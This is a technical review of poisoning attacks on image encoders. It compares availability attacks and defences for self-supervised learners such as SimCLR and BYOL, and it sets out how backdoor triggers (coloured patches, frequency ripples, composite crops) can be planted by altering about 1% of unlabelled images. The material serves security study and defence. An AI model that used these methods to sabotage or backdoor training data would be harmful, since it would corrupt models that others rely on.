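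Differences of a point or so in this table may mean nothing. SimCLR scored 91.8% on the complete clean dataset. Leaving out 5% of the images seems to have lowered accuracy by 2.3 points, while leaving out another 5% lowered it by only 0.3. The effect of removing data should not be that uneven, so some of the variation is probably due to chance or to details of the training.

Attacks on supervised learning are even more sensitive to clean data. Huang, Styborski and colleagues (2026) tested eight of these attacks on CIFAR-10 in *Leveraging Imperfect Restoration for Data Availability Attack*. Supervised accuracy was between 10% and 33% with every image poisoned, and between 85% and 89% with 80% poisoned. The same network reached about 77% when trained on only the clean 20%. SimCLR, by contrast, still did worse with the 80% poisoned by the per-image version of Contrastive Poisoning than it did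 without those images.

Later attacks on contrastive learning still have this weakness. Under Wang, Zhu and Gao's strongest attack, SimCLR reached 32.3% accuracy when every image was poisoned, but 74.2% when 5% of the images were clean. They trained the probe on the same mixture, so the clean images may have helped the classifier as well as the encoder. In the tests by He and colleagues, the probe always learned from clean images, so the recovery in their table must come from the encoder.

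Whether this counts as failure depends on the attacker's aim. Much of this research is meant for owners who want to publish images without letting others train on them, and they may be content if the images are merely useless for training. In supervised experiments, *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts* (2021) found that adding the poisoned part of a dataset to the clean part improved accuracy little, and that poisoning only some classes still worked well against those classes. He and colleagues give the example of a hospital that shares pathology slides and can alter all of them. A saboteur who wants to ruin an encoder trained on many people's images achieves very little by making a few of those images useless.

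The scale of current datasets makes sabotage harder still. DINOv2, an encoder from 2023, learned from 142 million images selected from 1.2 billion found on the web (Gupta and Passerone, 2026, *Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness*). Poisoning half of the selected images would mean perturbing 71 million. Computing the perturbations might be feasible. ImageNet-100 took He and colleagues 20 to 30 hours on four processors, and if the computing time grew in proportion, 400 processors could handle 71 million images in about a week. Getting control of half the images that the curators select is much harder.

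Perturbation attacks may not always need to poison such a large share of the data, however. In *Beyond Full Poisoning*, Zhe and Sakuma (2024) designed a supervised attack for mixtures of clean and poisoned images. To imitate flipped labels with changed inputs, they begin with a network trained on wrong labels, then perturb correctly labelled images so that training on them leads towards that network's weights. With 40% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, accuracy fell from about 94% to 72.0%.

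That result required changes of up to 25/255 per pixel, about a tenth of the full range. At the usual 8/255, accuracy stayed at 92.3%, and even the larger changes had little effect when only 20% of the images were poisoned. An attacker could perhaps do something similar to a contrastive learner by steering it towards a deliberately bad encoder, but could not use wrong labels to produce that encoder directly, because the contrastive loss uses no labels.

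### Newer encoders

Contrastive Poisoning was developed when SimCLR, MoCo and BYOL were the standard methods, and He and colleagues tested it only on convolutional networks. Huang, Styborski and colleagues extended the testing slightly, to MoCo v3, with an attack first presented in 2024. It passes all the images of a class through the same filter, which changes their fine detail, and it reduced MoCo v3's accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 75.5% to 10.6%. That test also used a convolutional network, ResNet-18, and the filter's changes were not limited to 8/255 per pixel.

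Nobody appears to have published an availability attack designed for DINO encoders or for masked autoencoders, which learn by filling in hidden parts of an image. But the DINO family shares the features that Contrastive Poisoning exploits. *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021) introduced DINO, which trains a student network to predict the output of a teacher network, a momentum encoder. *Pretext Matters* (2026) explains that the student receives both small and large crops of the image while the teacher receives only large ones, so the student has to match a detail to the whole scene.

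A pattern that survives cropping could make this matching easy too, though it would have to work in small crops as well as large ones. To craft it, an attacker could backpropagate the loss through both networks, as He and colleagues did for BYOL. DINOv2 and DINOv3 also hide parts of the image and train the student to predict what is missing, which might preserve some useful features even if the matching task failed. An experiment is needed to find out whether the attack would work.

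Masked autoencoders are harder to judge because they don't match views, so there is no alignment to spoil. An attacker would need a different shortcut, possibly a faint code in each part of the image that describes the neighbouring parts, which the network could decode to fill in the masked parts. It is unknown whether a limit of 8/255 per pixel leaves room for a useful code.

Many engineers also start from an existing encoder, whereas the victims in these experiments started from random weights. In *When Priors Backfire*, Li, Xu and colleagues report that unlearnable examples lose their effect when training begins with a pretrained model, because its existing features let it bypass the planted shortcut. They did not study Contrastive Poisoning, but if an encoder can already match two crops of a clean frog image, learning the attacker's pattern would reduce its loss by less.

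## Seven poisons compared on supervised and self-supervised learners, and the defences tried

Most of the evidence that contrastive learning resists attacks built for supervised learning came from two attacks on one dataset of small images. Styborski, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Exploiting Supervised Poison Vulnerability to Strengthen Self-Supervised Defense*, tested this resistance more widely by training supervised and self-supervised learners on seven poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-100. An earlier benchmark, *APBench* (Qin and colleagues, 2023), covers nine attacks on supervised learning and two on unsupervised learning. But according to Styborski and colleagues, it tested only one of their seven poisons, Contrastive Poisoning, on a self-supervised learner.

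### The seven poisons

All seven poisons alter every training image and leave every label correct. The first six target supervised learning.

- **Adversarial poisoning:** Perturb each image so that a trained classifier assigns it to a wrong class. In *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), changes of at most 4/255 cut a network's accuracy on the full ImageNet from 66.6% to 3.6%.
- **Unlearnable examples:** Add error-minimising noise that gives away the label.
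- **Robust unlearnable examples:** Do the same with noise designed to survive adversarial training.
- **Linearly separable poisons:** Add patterns that even a linear classifier could sort into classes without the pictures. These come from *Availability Attacks Create Shortcuts*.
- **One-pixel shortcut:** Set one pixel to the same colour in every image of a class, as *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) proposed.
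- **CUDA (convolution-based unlearnable dataset):** Blur all the images of a class with the same filter. *Learning from Convolution-based Unlearnable Datasets* (2024) gives the usual filter size as 3 by 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and 9 by 9 for ImageNet-100.
- **Contrastive Poisoning:** Make the two views of each image easy to match.

Each pixel could change by at most 16/255 in the linearly separable poisons and 8/255 in the others, except CUDA and the one-pixel shortcut, which have no such limit.

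### Accuracy on small and large images

The table gives accuracy on clean test images. "Strong augmentation" means the supervised network trained with the kind of augmentations SimCLR uses. An asterisk marks poisons for which the ImageNet-100 training set had 26,000 images instead of 130,000.

| Poison | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, SimCLR | ImageNet-100, supervised | ImageNet-100, supervised, strong augmentation | ImageNet-100, SimCLR |
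|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 93.9% | 90.6% | 77.7% | 75.5% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial poisoning* | 12.5% | 75.8% | 8.2% | 16.5% | 41.8% |
| Unlearnable examples* | 32.5% | 88.5% | 6.3% | 34.5% | 50.0% |
| Robust unlearnable examples | 18.9% | 86.7% | 14.2% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| Linearly separable poisons | 21.5% | 88.9% | 6.6% | 49.3% | 62.1% |
| One-pixel shortcut | 27.2% | 87.8% | 51.0% | 63.7% | 62.2% |
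| CUDA | 21.9% | 66.6% | 6.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |
| Contrastive Poisoning* | 93.6% | 73.1% | 57.5% | 60.4% | 14.8% |
| Average of the seven poisons | 32.6% | 81.0% | 21.4% | 41.5% | 46.1% |

SimCLR did better than ordinary supervised training against every poison except Contrastive Poisoning. On CIFAR-10, four of the poisons lowered its score by less than 4 points. On ImageNet-100, its average score was more than double the supervised network's, but 25 points below its score on clean images.

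CUDA did the most harm to SimCLR of the six poisons that target supervised learning, cutting its accuracy on ImageNet-100 from 71.0% to 26.1% with a full-size training set. CUDA blurs the whole image, so every crop contains the shortcut, whereas many crops leave out a shortcut made of a single coloured pixel. The blur also survives conversion to grey. Huang, Styborski and colleagues rate CUDA as the most robust attack across both kinds of learner, but consider its effect on self-supervised learning inadequate.

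Changing the self-supervised method made little difference. MoCo, BYOL and SimSiam (a simpler relative of BYOL without a momentum encoder) scored between 27.6% and 31.4% under the CUDA poison. Across all seven poisons, MoCo averaged 49.4% and BYOL 47.6%, slightly more than SimCLR, but both also scored about 4 points more than SimCLR on clean images.

The linear probe in these tests also learned from poisoned images, so some of the damage may come from the probe. Styborski and colleagues plotted the SimCLR features of three kinds of fish after CUDA poisoning. The clean images formed one cluster regardless of species, far from the poisoned images, and the probe had seen no examples from that cluster. A probe trained on clean images might have separated the species better, but we can't tell from the plot because it compresses 512 dimensions into two.

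### Smaller training sets and a different result for Contrastive Poisoning

Three of the poisons take a long time to compute for large images, so Styborski and colleagues used only a fifth of ImageNet-100 for them. A smaller training set lowers accuracy even without poisoning. SimCLR lost 13 points when He and colleagues trained it on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10.

The benchmark includes no clean run with 26,000 images, so the damage from these three poisons can only be estimated roughly, using other poisoned runs as the baseline. The supervised network's 57.5% under Contrastive Poisoning is probably close to its clean accuracy at this size, because that poison hardly affects supervised learning on CIFAR-10. For SimCLR, the nearest equivalent is the 50.0% it reached on unlearnable examples, which barely affected it on CIFAR-10.

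If SimCLR's clean accuracy with 26,000 images is between 50% and 71%, adversarial poisoning lowered its accuracy by 8 to 29 points. Contrastive Poisoning lowered it by 35 to 56 points, which is severe even at the low end.

When Styborski and colleagues tested Contrastive Poisoning on CIFAR-10, it did much less harm than its inventors had reported, leaving SimCLR at 73.1% accuracy instead of 44.9%. Both groups used SimCLR to make a separate perturbation for each image. But Styborski and colleagues trained the victim for 400 passes over the data instead of 1,000, used a temperature of 0.2 instead of 0.5, and added blur to the augmentations. They also trained the probe on poisoned images, but this is unlikely to explain the gap, because Wang, Zhu and Gao did the same and measured 38.7%.

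Blur is a plausible cause, since He and colleagues hadn't optimised their perturbations to survive it. But when they tried it as a defence, mild blur raised accuracy only to 47.8% and heavy blur only to 59.7%. Finding the cause would require changing the settings one at a time. On ImageNet-100 the discrepancy is reversed, with 14.8% here and 48.2% in the original paper, where SimCLR was trained on the full dataset and the probe on clean images.

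### The missing labels or the heavy augmentation

SimCLR's objective ignores labels, and it uses much stronger augmentations than ordinary supervised training. The supervised network with strong augmentation helps to separate the effects of these two differences. Excluding Contrastive Poisoning, which targets the contrastive objective, the ImageNet-100 averages are 15.4% for ordinary supervised training, 38.4% with strong augmentation and 51.3% for SimCLR. Augmentation therefore accounts for 23 of the 36 points gained, and the change of objective for the other 13.

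With the four poisons that have full-size training sets, augmentation accounts for a larger share of the improvement. Average accuracy is 19.5% for ordinary supervised training, 44.8% for supervised training with strong augmentation, and 53.9% for SimCLR. SimCLR's raw accuracy somewhat understates its resistance because its clean score is lower. Measured from each method's own clean score, the losses are 58, 31 and 17 points respectively, so adding augmentation still makes a larger difference than moving from there to SimCLR.

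How much of SimCLR's resistance comes from augmentation and how much from its objective also depends on the poison. Strong augmentation made the supervised network as resistant as SimCLR to the one-pixel shortcut. Against adversarial poisoning, it added only 8 points, and SimCLR's objective added another 25. Adversarial poisoning gives an image features that a classifier associates with another class, and these may survive cropping and colour changes about as well as the real features.

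Styborski and colleagues credit the objective, based on three measurements of the encoders' features: the average cosine similarity between poisoned images of the same class, the similarity between a poisoned image and its clean original, and the effective rank, which is roughly the number of independent directions the features use, out of 512. The table gives averages over all seven poisons.

| Training | Similarity within a class | Similarity to the clean original | Effective rank |
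|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 0.78 | 0.70 | 16.7 |
| Supervised, strong augmentation | 0.79 | 0.79 | 16.4 |
| SimCLR | 0.47 | 0.86 | 59.6 |

Augmentation barely changed the similarity within a class or the effective rank, while the contrastive objective changed both a great deal. But supervised training also makes features within a class similar on clean data, so that similarity doesn't show that a network relies on poison. Similarity between the features of a poisoned image and those of its clean original is a more direct test, because a network unaffected by the perturbation would give both images the same features. Augmentation accounted for 0.09 of the 0.16 improvement in this measure, which agrees with the accuracy figures. SimCLR's features are more varied, but these measurements don't establish how much of its protection comes from that variety.

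Conversion to grey may be the most protective augmentation against error-minimising noise. Wang, Zhu and Gao made this noise more damaging to SimCLR by generating it under stronger cropping, colour changes and conversion to grey. SimCLR's accuracy was 83.5% when they strengthened none of these and 52.4% when they strengthened all three. When they strengthened only one, accuracy was 88.7% for cropping, 79.4% for colour changes and 58.7% for conversion to grey.

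### Attacks on both kinds of learner

At NeurIPS 2024, Wang, Zhu and Gao presented two attacks that exploit this weakness. In augmented unlearnable examples (AUE), the attacker alternately trains a classifier and adjusts the noise to lower the classifier's loss, with all three augmentations strengthened in both steps. In augmented adversarial poisoning (AAP), the attacker first trains a classifier under strong augmentation and then perturbs each image in 250 small steps. The targeted version pushes the image towards a particular wrong class, and the untargeted version raises the loss.

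Neither attack uses a contrastive loss, but Wang, Zhu and Gao argue that a supervised loss can partly take its place. Two views of an image have the same label, so a network that classifies both accurately has to give them similar outputs. They work this out for a simplified network whose feature vectors have length 1 and as many entries as there are classes. Suppose its last layer also preserves distances, and let ε be its average squared error, divided by the number of classes n. For at least a share 1 − 2√ε of pairs of views,

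$$\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j) > 1 - 2n\sqrt{\varepsilon}$$

With ten classes and an error of one in a million, at least 99.8% of pairs have a similarity above 0.98. Noise that makes classification easy under strong augmentation therefore also makes it easy to match views. The argument is weaker for the other half of the contrastive task, telling different images apart, because a classifier has no reason to separate two images of the same class.

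Liu, Backes and Zhang (2023), in *Transferable Availability Poisoning Attacks*, use the contrastive and supervised losses directly. Their attack, Transferable Poisoning, uses one network with two output layers. In each round, the attacker trains the network on the contrastive loss and adjusts the perturbations to lower it, then does the same with the supervised loss. The contrastive loss is a plain sum of alignment and uniformity, and perturbations made with it transfer between methods better than those made with SimCLR's own loss.

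The perturbations must be made with a shared network to work against every type of learner. When Liu, Backes and Zhang used two separate networks, one type of learner still reached 84.1% on the poisoned images, while the shared version held every learner to 41.7% or less. They suggest that perturbations made with unrelated networks act like random noise on each other.

The table compares the attacks on CIFAR-10. The last row comes from Liu, Backes and Zhang, and the others come from Wang, Zhu and Gao. Both groups trained the probe on poisoned images.

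| Attack | Supervised | SimCLR | MoCo | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 95.5% | 91.3% | 91.5% | 92.3% | 90.7% |
| Contrastive Poisoning, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 38.7% | 69.3% | 79.5% | 29.2% |
| AUE | 18.9% | 52.4% | 57.0% | 58.2% | 34.5% |
| AAP, targeted | 9.2% | 39.1% | 40.4% | 43.3% | 42.1% |
| AAP, untargeted | 29.7% | 32.3% | 23.2% | 35.5% | 34.1% |
| Transferable Poisoning | 37.3% | 35.4% | 31.0% | 38.6% | 15.6% |

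A victim who can choose between learners will use whichever works best, so the highest accuracy in each row shows how effective the poison is. That accuracy is 94.5% for Contrastive Poisoning, from supervised learning, and 35.5% for Untargeted AAP.

AUE was the stronger of the two augmented attacks on ImageNet-100, where Wang, Zhu and Gao report accuracy between 4.7% and 7.5% for all five learners. Poisoning CIFAR-10 with AUE took 2.7 hours on one graphics processor, compared with 48 hours for Contrastive Poisoning on the same machine.

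Liu, Backes and Zhang reran AUE and found it much weaker than its inventors had reported. On CIFAR-100, the inventors reported that AUE cut SimCLR's accuracy to 13.6%, but in the rerun accuracy was 61.1%, close to the 63.5% reached with clean data. On MiniImageNet, a set of photographs in 100 classes, accuracy was 15.0% in the inventors' test and 54.2% in the rerun, although the two groups prepared the dataset differently. AUE's very low scores on ImageNet-100 therefore need an independent test. Liu, Backes and Zhang report similarly low scores for their own attack, with no learner above 9.3% on MiniImageNet.

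AUE and AAP also damage the encoder less than it appears from the table. When Wang, Zhu and Gao trained the probe on clean images, SimCLR recovered part of its accuracy under both attacks, while Contrastive Poisoning did about as much harm as before. Smaller perturbations also do less harm. Under the three augmented attacks, SimCLR reached between 59.8% and 70.1% with a limit of 4/255 per pixel, and at least 84.8% with 2/255.

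Later work has not clearly produced a stronger attack on SimCLR. *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work* (2026) adds strong augmentation to a new supervised attack and reports 52.8% on CIFAR-10, about the same as AUE. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) instead changes the victim model, testing unlearnable examples on networks that start from pretrained weights, where Li and colleagues found that such examples lose their effect.

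### Defences that need no labels

Adversarial training can work without labels if the program perturbs one view of an image to make it harder to match with the other, so that the encoder has to match them without relying on fragile patterns. An elaborate version tested by He and colleagues also uses each image's fine detail and automatically generated labels.

They also proposed a new augmentation based on matrix completion, which fills in missing entries in a table of numbers. The augmentation deletes each pixel with a probability of one in four, then reconstructs the image from its strongest patterns, discarding half of the singular values. Photographs are fairly smooth, so these patterns describe them well, but the attacker's fine texture probably depends more on the discarded ones.

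The table gives SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-10 under Contrastive Poisoning. Without a defence, accuracy was 44.9% with one perturbation per image and about 68% with one per class.

| Defence | One perturbation per image | One per class | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Matrix completion | 85.6% | 88.2% | 86.9% |
| Adversarial training | 79.3% | 82.3% | 80.8% |
| Strong random noise | 73.6% | 73.6% | 73.6% |
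| Mild random noise | 54.1% | 90.3% | 72.2% |
| Cutting out a square | 47.7% | 75.0% | 61.4% |

Matrix completion came closest to the clean score of 91.8%, but the attacker had not prepared for this defence. An attacker who expected it could try to optimise the perturbations so that they still work after it, as Contrastive Poisoning already does for cropping and colour changes. He et al. tested the defence only on CIFAR-10.

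Wang, Zhu and Gao obtained similar results against AUE and AAP with contrastive adversarial training, which gave SimCLR an accuracy of 77.5% to 80.9%. Cleaning the images first with a diffusion model, a type of image generator, gave 79.9% to 83.1%. Simple blurring gave 69.1% to 78.9% and required almost no computation.

Adversarial training helped much less on larger images. In the ImageNet-100 benchmark, it raised SimCLR's accuracy under Contrastive Poisoning from 14.8% to 44.0% and under CUDA from 26.1% to 31.8%, but lowered it for the other five poisons. It also cut accuracy on clean images from 71.0% to 60.9%. Styborski and colleagues allowed the defence to change each pixel by at most 4/255, half of what most of the attackers could use. A higher limit might have given more protection but reduced accuracy on clean images further.

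### VESPR, a defence that uses the labels

Styborski and colleagues' own defence, VESPR, takes advantage of how readily a supervised classifier learns the poison. A perturbation that confuses such a classifier should mostly disrupt the attacker's patterns, since these are what the classifier relies on. A training step works as follows:

1. Make two augmented views of an image, x and x⁺.
2. Find the change δ* to x, of at most 4/255 per pixel, that most increases the classification loss for the image's label y.
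3. Train one encoder both to match the changed view with x⁺ and to classify it correctly.

The total loss gives the two tasks equal weight:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{CL}}(x+\delta^*,\,x^+) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L_{\text{CE}}(x+\delta^*,\,y)$$

Here $L_{\text{CL}}$ is the contrastive loss, which also uses other images as wrong matches, and $L_{\text{CE}}$ is the usual classification loss. The table compares VESPR with its components on ImageNet-100. "AT" means adversarial training, and "lowest" is the accuracy under the most damaging of the seven poisons.

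| Training | Clean images | Average under poison | Lowest |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Supervised | 77.7% | 21.4% | 6.1% |
| Supervised, AT | 69.8% | 44.3% | 28.9% |
| SimCLR | 71.0% | 46.1% | 14.8% |
| SimCLR, AT | 60.9% | 44.8% | 31.8% |
| SimCLR and supervised together | 79.7% | 51.2% | 21.8% |
| VESPR | 74.8% | 55.4% | 45.2% |

VESPR's advantage is greatest against the worst poisons. Training on both tasks without perturbations averages 51.2%, but accuracy under CUDA is only 21.8%. VESPR raises that to 45.2%. Adding random noise to the combined training instead gives 24.0%, and choosing the perturbations with the contrastive loss gives 36.6%, so the classifier's guidance matters. Against linearly separable poisons, though, plain SimCLR reaches 62.1% and VESPR 56.3%.

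The defence depends on the whole classifier more than on the encoder. When Styborski and colleagues froze a VESPR encoder and trained a new linear probe on the poisoned images, average accuracy fell to 46.4%, almost the same as SimCLR's, and accuracy under CUDA fell to 20.5%. These tests don't measure how the encoder performs with a probe trained on clean images, which an engineer who wants an encoder for other tasks would need to know.

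VESPR also needs a label for every training image, so it can't protect pretraining on unlabelled data. Using labels exposes the encoder to label flipping, which self-supervised pretraining avoids. A wrong label would affect both the perturbation and the classification loss, and both influence the encoder. Styborski and colleagues did not test VESPR with wrong labels.

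## Backdoors planted by altering a small share of unlabelled images

An availability attack on a contrastive learner has to spoil the features of ordinary images, and every clean image in the training set weakens it. That is why Contrastive Poisoning did almost no harm once four-fifths of CIFAR-10 was clean. A backdoor only requires the encoder to learn one extra pattern, the trigger, and give it features like those of a class the attacker chose. Clean images don't contain the trigger, so even a large number of them does little to make the encoder unlearn it. The encoder can still learn normally from everything else, so its accuracy on clean images, which is what engineers usually check, hardly changes. In most of the experiments below, the attacker altered or added no more than 1% of the images.

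### A patch that appears on one category

In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) chose a category of ImageNet-100, such as Rottweiler, and pasted a small coloured square at a random position on half of its images, about 650 images or 0.5% of the dataset. They pretrained encoders on the altered dataset and trained linear probes on clean images, using 1% of the labels. Then they pasted the same square on every validation image and counted the false positives, meaning images of other categories that the probe classified as Rottweilers.

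The table gives averages over ten categories, each with its own patch. Each test had 4,950 images from other categories. MSF is related to BYOL but also matches an image with its nearest neighbours, and Jigsaw trains the network to predict the order of shuffled pieces of an image.

| Pretraining method | Accuracy on clean images, clean encoder | Accuracy on clean images, backdoored encoder | False positives with patch, clean encoder | False positives with patch, backdoored encoder |
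|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MoCo v2 | 49.9% | 50.1% | 23 | 461 |
| BYOL | 60.0% | 61.6% | 15 | 1,442 |
| MSF | 59.0% | 60.1% | 13 | 830 |
| Jigsaw | 19.2% | 20.2% | 47 | 58 |
| Rotation prediction | 20.3% | 20.3% | 49 | 63 |

With BYOL, the patch caused an average of 29% of the other images to be classified as the target category, though the number ranged from 289 images for vacuum cleaners to 3,682 for gas masks. Training the probe on 10% of the labels instead of 1% raised BYOL's average to 1,872 images, even though the extra labels were all correct.

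Saha and colleagues suggest that the encoder can easily match two views by the patch, because it looks much the same in both. Since the patch appears only on Rottweilers, the encoder learns to associate it with them. When they put the patch in only one of the two views, MoCo v2's false positives fell from 461 to 52.

Rotation prediction does not match views of an image. A patch might reveal an image's rotation, but associating the patch with a category does not help the network predict that rotation. This probably explains why the backdoor had so little effect on rotation prediction, which Tao and colleagues had damaged badly by perturbing the whole training set. Rotation prediction would still be a poor defence because its features are much weaker. A masked autoencoder also seemed fairly resistant, with false positives rising only from 13 to 82. But Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that whole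 network instead of training a probe, so it is unclear which difference protected it.

The attack weakened quickly with fewer poisoned images. With MoCo v2, poisoning 1% of the dataset produced 1,683 false positives, while poisoning 0.05%, or about 65 images, produced hardly more than a clean encoder did. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred poisoned images might still be enough in a much larger dataset, but their two tests on the full ImageNet give this only weak support. In the first, they patched every Rottweiler image, about 1,300, and the patch sent about 2% of validation images to that category. The same number of poisoned images in ImageNet-100 had affected 34% on average. The patch had a wider effect, though, since the five most common wrong answers were all dog breeds. In the second test, they patched a tenth of the images in each of ten cat categories, and five of the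 ten most common wrong answers were kinds of cat. The most common, Egyptian cat, took about 3% of validation images.

### A trigger that survives augmentation

Random cropping often removes a trigger patch. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2023) presents CTRL, an attack whose trigger covers the whole image, so every crop contains some of it. The attack strengthens certain frequencies in the colour channels, which adds a fine, regular ripple that people can hardly see.

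The attacker adds the ripple to images of the target class. Li and colleagues compared the ripple with the patch from Saha and colleagues, poisoning 1% of the dataset with each. They measured success as the share of test images containing the trigger that the classifier assigned to the target class. The ImageNet-100 images in this test were only 64 pixels wide.

| Dataset and method | Accuracy on clean images with CTRL | CTRL success | Patch success |
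|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 80.5% | 85.3% | 33.2% |
| CIFAR-10, BYOL | 82.2% | 61.9% | 46.2% |
| CIFAR-10, SimSiam | 82.0% | 74.9% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 47.6% | 68.8% | 4.2% |
| CIFAR-100, BYOL | 50.8% | 42.3% | 6.3% |
| CIFAR-100, SimSiam | 52.6% | 83.9% | 4.9% |
| ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 42.2% | 20.4% | 10.2% |
| ImageNet-100, BYOL | 45.9% | 37.9% | 7.6% |
| ImageNet-100, SimSiam | 40.2% | 39.2% | 5.5% |

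The attack reached the paper's headline success rate of 99% on CIFAR-10 when the ripple was five times as strong at test time as in training. At equal strength, it succeeded 36% of the time. The results in the table are for a test ripple twice as strong as the training one.

On CIFAR-100 with SimCLR, poisoning 0.1% of the images gave an attack success rate of 12%, and poisoning 0.5% gave 59%. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network for CIFAR-10 instead of training only a classifier, the attack still succeeded 71.7% of the time, down from 86.3%.

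To explain the attack, they use a simplified encoder that blends the features of an image x with those of the trigger r:

$$f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)$$

Here α is the trigger's weight in the blend. Contrastive training raises the similarity between two views of the poisoned image. Writing x⁺ and r⁺ for the second view and multiplying out the product of the two blends gives a term for matching the image with itself, a term for matching the trigger with itself, and

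$$\alpha(1-\alpha)\big[f(x)^\top f(r^+) + f(r)^\top f(x^+)\big]$$

This last term is larger when the trigger's features resemble those of the image. The image belongs to the target class, so training moves the trigger's features towards that class.

Li and colleagues prove that a triggered image from another class then has an average similarity to clean target images of at least α − ε/(2(1−α)), where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.1, this lower limit is 0.04 at α = 0.1, peaks at about 0.55 when α is near 0.78, and is below zero at α = 0.95. Their measurements are consistent with the similarity itself also falling, although the lower limit alone doesn't prove that it does. As they strengthened the trigger, the share of target-class images among a triggered image's nearest neighbours rose to 100% and then dropped to zero. Attack success also rose and then fell, but with a delay. With a very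 strong trigger, the encoder apparently places triggered images in a group of their own.

At moderate strengths, triggered images lie among real images of the target class, which makes them hard to detect. SCAn, a detector that looks for statistical oddities in the features, found 97% of triggered images for a patch backdoor and 63% for a ripple backdoor in supervised networks, but 28% for CTRL. It wrongly flagged 0.5% of clean images in each case. The defence that Huang, Li and colleagues built on SimCLR features relied on poisoned images lying near their true class. CTRL's poisoned training images already belong to the target class, so their position doesn't expose them.

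CTRL's success depends heavily on the victim's augmentations. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, retested it and found success rates of at most 4.7% on ImageNet-100 and between 11% and 22% on CIFAR-10. When they removed blur from the augmentations, the CIFAR-10 rates rose to between 40% and 81%. Li and colleagues had trained their encoders without blur, although it is a standard part of SimCLR. Accuracy on clean images was also two or three points higher with blur. A coarser ripple could get past the blur, but people would notice it more easily.

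### Cropping that pairs two pictures

Contrastive learning relies on the assumption that two crops of an image show the same subject. An attacker can break this assumption with a composite image that contains two different pictures side by side. If one crop falls on each picture, training makes the two pictures' features more similar.

*PoisonedEncoder* (Liu, Jia and Gong, 2022) first used composites without a trigger. The attacker wants the classifier to mislabel one particular, unaltered photograph, for example a certain stop sign as a speed limit sign. The composites combine that photograph with pictures of the target class. The researchers added 500 composites to CIFAR-10 (1% of the dataset), pretrained SimCLR encoders and trained classifiers for other tasks. The attack succeeded in eight of ten trials on STL-10 objects, nine of ten on face masks and five of ten on satellite images. Accuracy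 on other images usually changed by less than a percentage point. When the encoder was pretrained on the full ImageNet, the attack succeeded in seven of ten trials on face masks. Ten trials give only a rough estimate of the success rate, but the attack clearly works on more than one kind of task.

They also tested a version with a large trigger, covering nearly a tenth of each picture. Its composites put triggered pictures of other classes beside clean pictures of the target class. Again with 1% poisoning, the attack succeeded on 96.5% of triggered STL-10 images.

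Chen and colleagues developed this idea further in Noisy Alignment. A panda with a patch on it still looks like a panda, and those features can outweigh the patch. Let u be a vector of length 1 that points towards the target class. The features of the triggered panda have a part of size α along u and a remainder v⊥ at right angles to it, so their similarity to the target is

$$\frac{\alpha}{\sqrt{\alpha^2+\|v_\perp\|^2}}$$

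If α is 0.6 and the remainder has length 0.8, the similarity is 0.6. Halving the remainder raises the similarity to 0.83 without changing α. Training on composites of triggered pandas and target pictures both raises α and shrinks the remainder, because the encoder learns to respond to the patch and ignore the panda beneath it.

This may also explain why the patch failed in Saha and colleagues' control experiment when it appeared in only one view. Both views showed a Rottweiler, so the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch. In a composite, the view with the patch shows a different subject, and the patch is the only consistent sign that the other view contains the target class.

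Chen and colleagues tested several attacks on ImageNet-100 with about 650 poisoned images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The last column lists results for an attacker who controls training and can feed the encoder any two images as matching views.

| Method | Accuracy on clean images with Noisy Alignment | Success, patch on target images | Success, Noisy Alignment | Success, attacker chooses pairs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
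| MoCo v2 | 68.3% | 50.9% | 84.8% | 97.3% |
| BYOL | 79.2% | 70.2% | 71.4% | 98.5% |
| SimSiam | 66.5% | 51.2% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| SimCLR | 70.1% | 33.9% | 64.8% | 97.7% |

The simple patch was much more successful here than in the original study, and Li and colleagues had measured success rates of only 5.5% to 10.2% with twice as many poisoned images. The encoders in this test were also more accurate on clean images. Better features may make a backdoor stronger, as giving the probe more labels did, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

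For comparison, Chen and colleagues trained an ordinary supervised network on the same patched images, with correct labels. The attack succeeded on 24.8% of triggered images, a lower rate than with any of the self-supervised methods. On CIFAR-10, which has smaller images, it succeeded more often against supervised learning (80.9%) than against the self-supervised methods (40% to 69%). Training without labels therefore gave no consistent protection from this backdoor.

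Noisy Alignment was tested on CIFAR-10 with 2,500 poisoned images, which is 5% of the dataset, not the 0.5% stated in the paper. Its success rates in these tests were between 73% and 86%.

An attack's success rate can also be misleading without a clean encoder for comparison. BLTO, an attack that trains a network to generate its triggers, succeeded about 99% of the time on CIFAR-10. But its triggers resembled the target class so closely that they also worked on clean encoders 80% to 90% of the time. Subtracting that baseline left Chen and colleagues with a difference of only 9 to 18 percentage points.

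### Whether the attacker still needs labels

The attacker doesn't change any labels in these attacks, but needs to know what some of the images show. Putting a patch on 650 pictures of Rottweilers requires finding them first, which amounts to labelling them. CTRL requires a set of target-class images, and Liu, Jia and Gong gave their attacker 50. This takes much less work than labelling a whole dataset, and an image search would find most of the images.

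After poisoned pretraining, the encoder represents triggered images with features like those of Rottweilers. The victim supplies the remaining labels by training a probe on correctly labelled examples, from which the probe learns to classify those features as "Rottweiler". Cleaning these labels can't remove the backdoor because they are already correct.

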